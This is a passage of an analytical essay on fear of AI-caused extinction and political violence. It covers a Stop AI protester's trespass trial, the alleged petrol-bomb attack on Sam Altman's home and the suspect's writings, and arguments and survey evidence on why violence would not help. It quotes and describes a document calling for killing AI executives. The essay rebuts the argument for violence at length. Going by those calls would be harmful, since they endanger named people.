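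Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about AI, testified for Kaufmyn. She was surprised that the jury still convicted her on every count. But jurors could believe everything an expert told them about the danger and still find that a protester had trespassed. California law excuses some crimes committed out of necessity, but only in an emergency, when a reasonable person would have thought the act necessary and the defendant had no adequate legal alternative. That defence would be difficult for anyone who could have protested legally nearby.

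Civil disobedience may also put off the people whose support a movement needs. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff tested this in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), a series of experiments in which participants read about different kinds of protest. Extreme tactics, such as blocking traffic or damaging property, made participants identify less with the protesters and support their cause less. But people can't support a cause they haven't heard of, and reporters are more likely to cover a hunger strike than a petition.

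Gazetteer SF describes Stop AI as struggling to gain support in San Francisco, despite growing public anger about data centres. About 20 protesters attended the press conference about Kaufmyn's sentence. She and the other organisers had already begun protesting outside City Hall instead of AI companies' offices, because they think politicians have to stop the companies.

Twenty people is very few for a belief that millions profess. Some believers may not be sincere, and others live far from San Francisco, but even a sincere believer nearby can reasonably doubt that one more protester would make a difference. Blocking a door also requires some hope of preventing catastrophe. Stop AI's position is only that AI will likely cause extinction, so its members may include many people who are less certain than the fatalists who stay at home. Researchers could test this by asking protesters how likely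 they think catastrophe is with a ban and without one.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The bomb set an outer gate on fire, but security staff put it out and nobody was hurt. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building.

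He faces state and federal charges. California prosecutors accuse him of trying to murder Altman and a security guard, and of attempted arson and attempted criminal threats, according to El Nuevo Día's *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026). WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) gives the possible state sentences as 19 years to life. He pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May. Federal prosecutors have charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10 years, and with damaging property using explosives, which carries up to 20.

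Prosecutors say that fear of extinction was his motive, citing a document that police allegedly found on him. According to Thubron's *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity*, the first part of the document calls for the killing of AI executives and investors and includes an admission of trying to kill Altman. The second part concerns "our impending extinction". No court has yet tested this evidence.

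Moreno-Gama had also written publicly about extinction. Between January and March he posted six long essays online. In one, "A Eulogy for Man", he compared building advanced AI to meetings between unequal civilisations that ended in conquest and genocide. He wrote that "a few insecure men at the top" had already made the choice for everyone else, and he praised a "Warrior" willing to kill for his ideas.

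Early reports called him a follower of PauseAI. The group replied that he had joined its public Discord server, an online chat forum, about two years earlier and had no other involvement. He posted 34 messages there. In December he wrote that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that the group banned people who called for violence. PauseAI condemned the attack and removed him from the server. According to The Decoder, a moderator began deleting his messages, as is usual after a ban, but stopped on realising that investigators might need them.

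His lawyer, the public defender Diamond Ward, blames a mental health crisis. She has said that he is autistic, that the case is a property crime at most, and that he had publicly advocated peaceful ways of dealing with the danger of AI. His parents said he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins maintains it was a targeted attack, and an FBI official called it planned. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a person with psychosis can plan an attack.

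At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that made him eligible for *diversion*, in which a judge suspends a prosecution while the accused receives treatment. His lawyer said that he had been in acute psychosis during the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment, but that the defence wasn't seeking diversion for now. The judge set 19 August for a preliminary hearing, where a court decides whether the evidence justifies a trial, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports. No court had yet ruled on the charges or on the defence's account of his mental state.

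Two days after the attack, someone in a passing car appeared to fire a shot at the same house. Police arrested two people for negligently discharging a gun, but Thubron reports no motive. Without evidence that fear of AI was the motive, the incident doesn't belong in a count of attacks inspired by that fear.

### Whether the stakes could justify violence

The moral argument for violence starts from a principle most people accept, that it can be right to use force against a killer when nothing else will save his victims. If AI threatens all 8 billion people alive, the argument goes, then an act that cut the risk by even one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, far more than it took. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, well short of near certainty, could make the same calculation.

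The flaw in this argument is its assumption that an attack would reduce the risk. Suppose that an attack had a 1% chance of delaying AI enough to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and a 5% chance of discrediting a ban that would have lowered it by the same amount. The attack would then raise the risk by 0.04 points, which is 3.2 million expected deaths. Higher stakes multiply the harm as well as the benefit, so they don't determine which is larger. Neither does a person's p(doom), since someone could be right that catastrophe is 95% likely and still be completely wrong about what an attack would do.

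People who expect catastrophe have their own reasons to think that violence would do more harm than good. Yudkowsky has publicly rejected individual violence because he thinks it wouldn't work. Several companies in more than one country are building advanced AI, and any of them could replace an executive. He wants governments to agree on a ban and enforce it, and he wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that they should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by air strike. Critics have described that as a call for violence too. Yudkowsky sees a difference because a state enforcing a treaty would be acting openly under rules that other states had accepted.

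An international ban would also depend on trust. Legislators would need to meet campaigners, worried employees to speak to outsiders, and rival companies to let inspectors in. After an attack, all of them would have reason to be more cautious, and a politician who had supported a pause might withdraw that support to avoid seeming to reward the attacker.

Historical evidence gives these objections some support. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. These campaigns sought to overthrow governments or win territory, so the figures can't predict whether a campaign against a technology would succeed. Some campaigns may also have turned violent because they were already failing. Still, the figures are evidence against the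 idea that violence works better when the stakes are high.

There is also a statistical reason for individuals to distrust their own conclusion that violence would help. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues call it the *unilateralist's curse*. If many people can each take a drastic step alone, the one who takes it is likely to be the one who has most overestimated its benefits. Suppose that 45 million people believe in the catastrophe and that each has only a one-in-ten-million chance of wrongly concluding that an attack would help. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 99%:

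1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^45,000,000 ≈ 0.99.

Someone who is almost alone in thinking that an attack is justified should therefore take the disagreement of millions of equally frightened people as evidence that he is wrong.

Many people would reject the argument even if the numbers supported violence, because they think it wrong to kill someone who isn't about to attack anyone. A believer might answer that waiting for an immediate threat only makes sense when there will still be time to stop it, and that with superintelligence there won't be. Even so, force in defence of others has to be a last resort, and peaceful options plainly still existed. In the year of the attack, a US senator announced a bill to ban superintelligence and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slower pace.

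### Forty-five million believers and very few attacks

If the Politico poll is right, about 45 million American adults are nearly certain of catastrophe (0.17 × 267 million). If ten of them a year attacked someone because of this belief, that would be one believer in 4.5 million, or one in about 2 million if only 8% of adults sincerely hold it. At the ordinary US murder rate of four or five per 100,000, a population of 45 million would have around 2,000 murders a year unrelated to AI.

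With so few attackers among so many believers, nobody could find the attackers by looking for believers. A test that identified all ten future attackers and wrongly flagged only 1% of the other believers would flag about 450,000 people, all but ten of them harmless. Police who watched everyone flagged would waste nearly all their time, and innocent people would learn to hide what they think.

Fear of extinction could be a necessary part of some attackers' motives and still be useless for predicting who will attack, because very few people who have that fear attack anyone.

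The most closely related large surveys concern belief in the biblical end times. *Trends in views of democracy and society and support for political violence* (Wintemute, Crawford and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 12,947 US adults from a randomly recruited panel in 2022, repeated with 9,385 of them in 2023 and 8,896 in 2024. The table shows how some of their answers changed.

| View | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
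|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree that the chaos in America is evidence of the end times | 19.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Strongly agree that there will be civil war in the next few years | 13.7% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| Violence is usually or always justified for at least one listed political aim | 32.5% | 25.3% | 26.2% |
| Violence is usually or always justified in general for an important political aim | 2.9% | 2.2% | 2.0% |

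In 2024 about as many Americans strongly believed that they were living in the end times as now call destruction by AI almost certain. But these totals can't show how many end-times believers also justified violence. The overlap could be anywhere from zero to 17.5% of Americans, and would be about 4.6% (0.175 × 0.262) if the two views were unrelated.

Between 2022 and 2023, support for violence in at least one cause fell by about seven points while belief in the end times fell by 1.5, so something else must explain most of the drop. The expectation of civil war fell by eight points over the same year. People may be more willing to justify force when they expect others to use it soon, although it could be a coincidence that both fell in a single year. Wintemute and colleagues had expected support for violence to rise in 2024, an election year, but found little or no change.

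The 26% is also less alarming than it sounds. It includes anyone who called violence "usually justified" for at least one of a long list of aims, from returning Donald Trump to the presidency to preventing racial discrimination. Only 2% said violence was usually justified when asked about it in general. Calling violence justified is much easier than committing it. Many people who believe in the end times expect God to bring them about, so they have less reason to attack a company than people who blame its engineers.

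### Who goes from belief to violence

Because belief predicts violence so poorly, researchers look for other differences between people who attack and people who don't. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko treat radical opinions and radical actions as separate problems. Most people with extreme opinions never break the law. Some people also join in violence because of a personal grievance, a friend who is already involved, or a wish for excitement or status, and adopt the opinions later.

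Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 lone-actor terrorists in *Bombing Alone* (2014) and found no common profile. About a third had a history of mental illness, and 64% had told family or friends that they intended to take part in terrorism. But the study included only attackers, so it can't show what sets them apart. Mental illness, for example, is common, and almost nobody who has it becomes a terrorist. Researchers would need to compare attackers with people of the same age and beliefs who stayed peaceful.

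Warnings that seem obvious after an attack can be hard to recognise beforehand. PauseAI's moderators found one of Moreno-Gama's messages ambiguous, which was reasonable, because an activist who says it is time to act usually means a march or a petition. PauseAI argues that people with real fears need peaceful channels, because without them more people will act alone and without support. This is plausible, since a friend is more likely than a forum moderator to notice that someone is unwell. But it is untested, and belonging to a group can also draw people into lawbreaking.

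A long prison sentence can still deter someone who expects the world to end soon. They would expect to serve only part of it, but that part would be nearly all the time they think they have left. With an extinction hazard *h*, a person sentenced to *t* years should expect to serve (1 − e^(−ht))/h of them, which is 3.3 years for a 19-year sentence and a hazard of 30% a year. Someone who values those years with family or friends has as much to lose as anyone else. People whom a sentence can't deter are more likely to have stopped valuing their own future, or to be too ill to weigh it up.

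### Responsibility for what listeners do

After the attack, Altman wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". He initially linked the attack to a critical magazine profile of him, which he called incendiary, but he later withdrew that word. He asked the industry to tone down its rhetoric and also wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified.

Critics of doom rhetoric argue more broadly that if famous experts keep telling millions of people that a few companies are about to kill their children, some listener will eventually conclude that attacking those companies is self-defence. These critics say this can happen even if the speakers don't want it to, because a large enough audience will include unstable people, and the speakers know this.

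People who give these warnings reply that they believe the danger is real and that keeping quiet would leave the public unable to prevent it. A doctor who reports a dangerous hospital isn't to blame if a stranger later assaults the manager. They can also point out that Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so the companies can't call the message reckless only when it comes from opponents. If the defence is right about Moreno-Gama's psychosis, he might have built his fears around some other subject had he never heard of AI.

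A warning about AI can combine several claims, though both sides tend to treat it as a single claim. "A Eulogy for Man" warns of danger, but it also says that a few selfish men are to blame and that they have already taken the decision out of everyone else's hands. A speaker can warn that catastrophe is nearly certain without calling engineers murderers or saying that politics has failed, and those claims do more than a high probability to make violence look like the only option left. Speakers are also responsible for how they respond when a follower hints at violence, and PauseAI's moderator warned Moreno-Gama four months before the attack.

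One unresolved criminal case can't show how much any of these messages contributed. Researchers could learn more from an experiment in which everyone reads the same estimate of the risk, but only some also read that named executives are to blame or that lawful action is useless. If those additions raised approval of violence and the estimate alone did not, campaigners could still warn people about the risk but leave out the other two claims.
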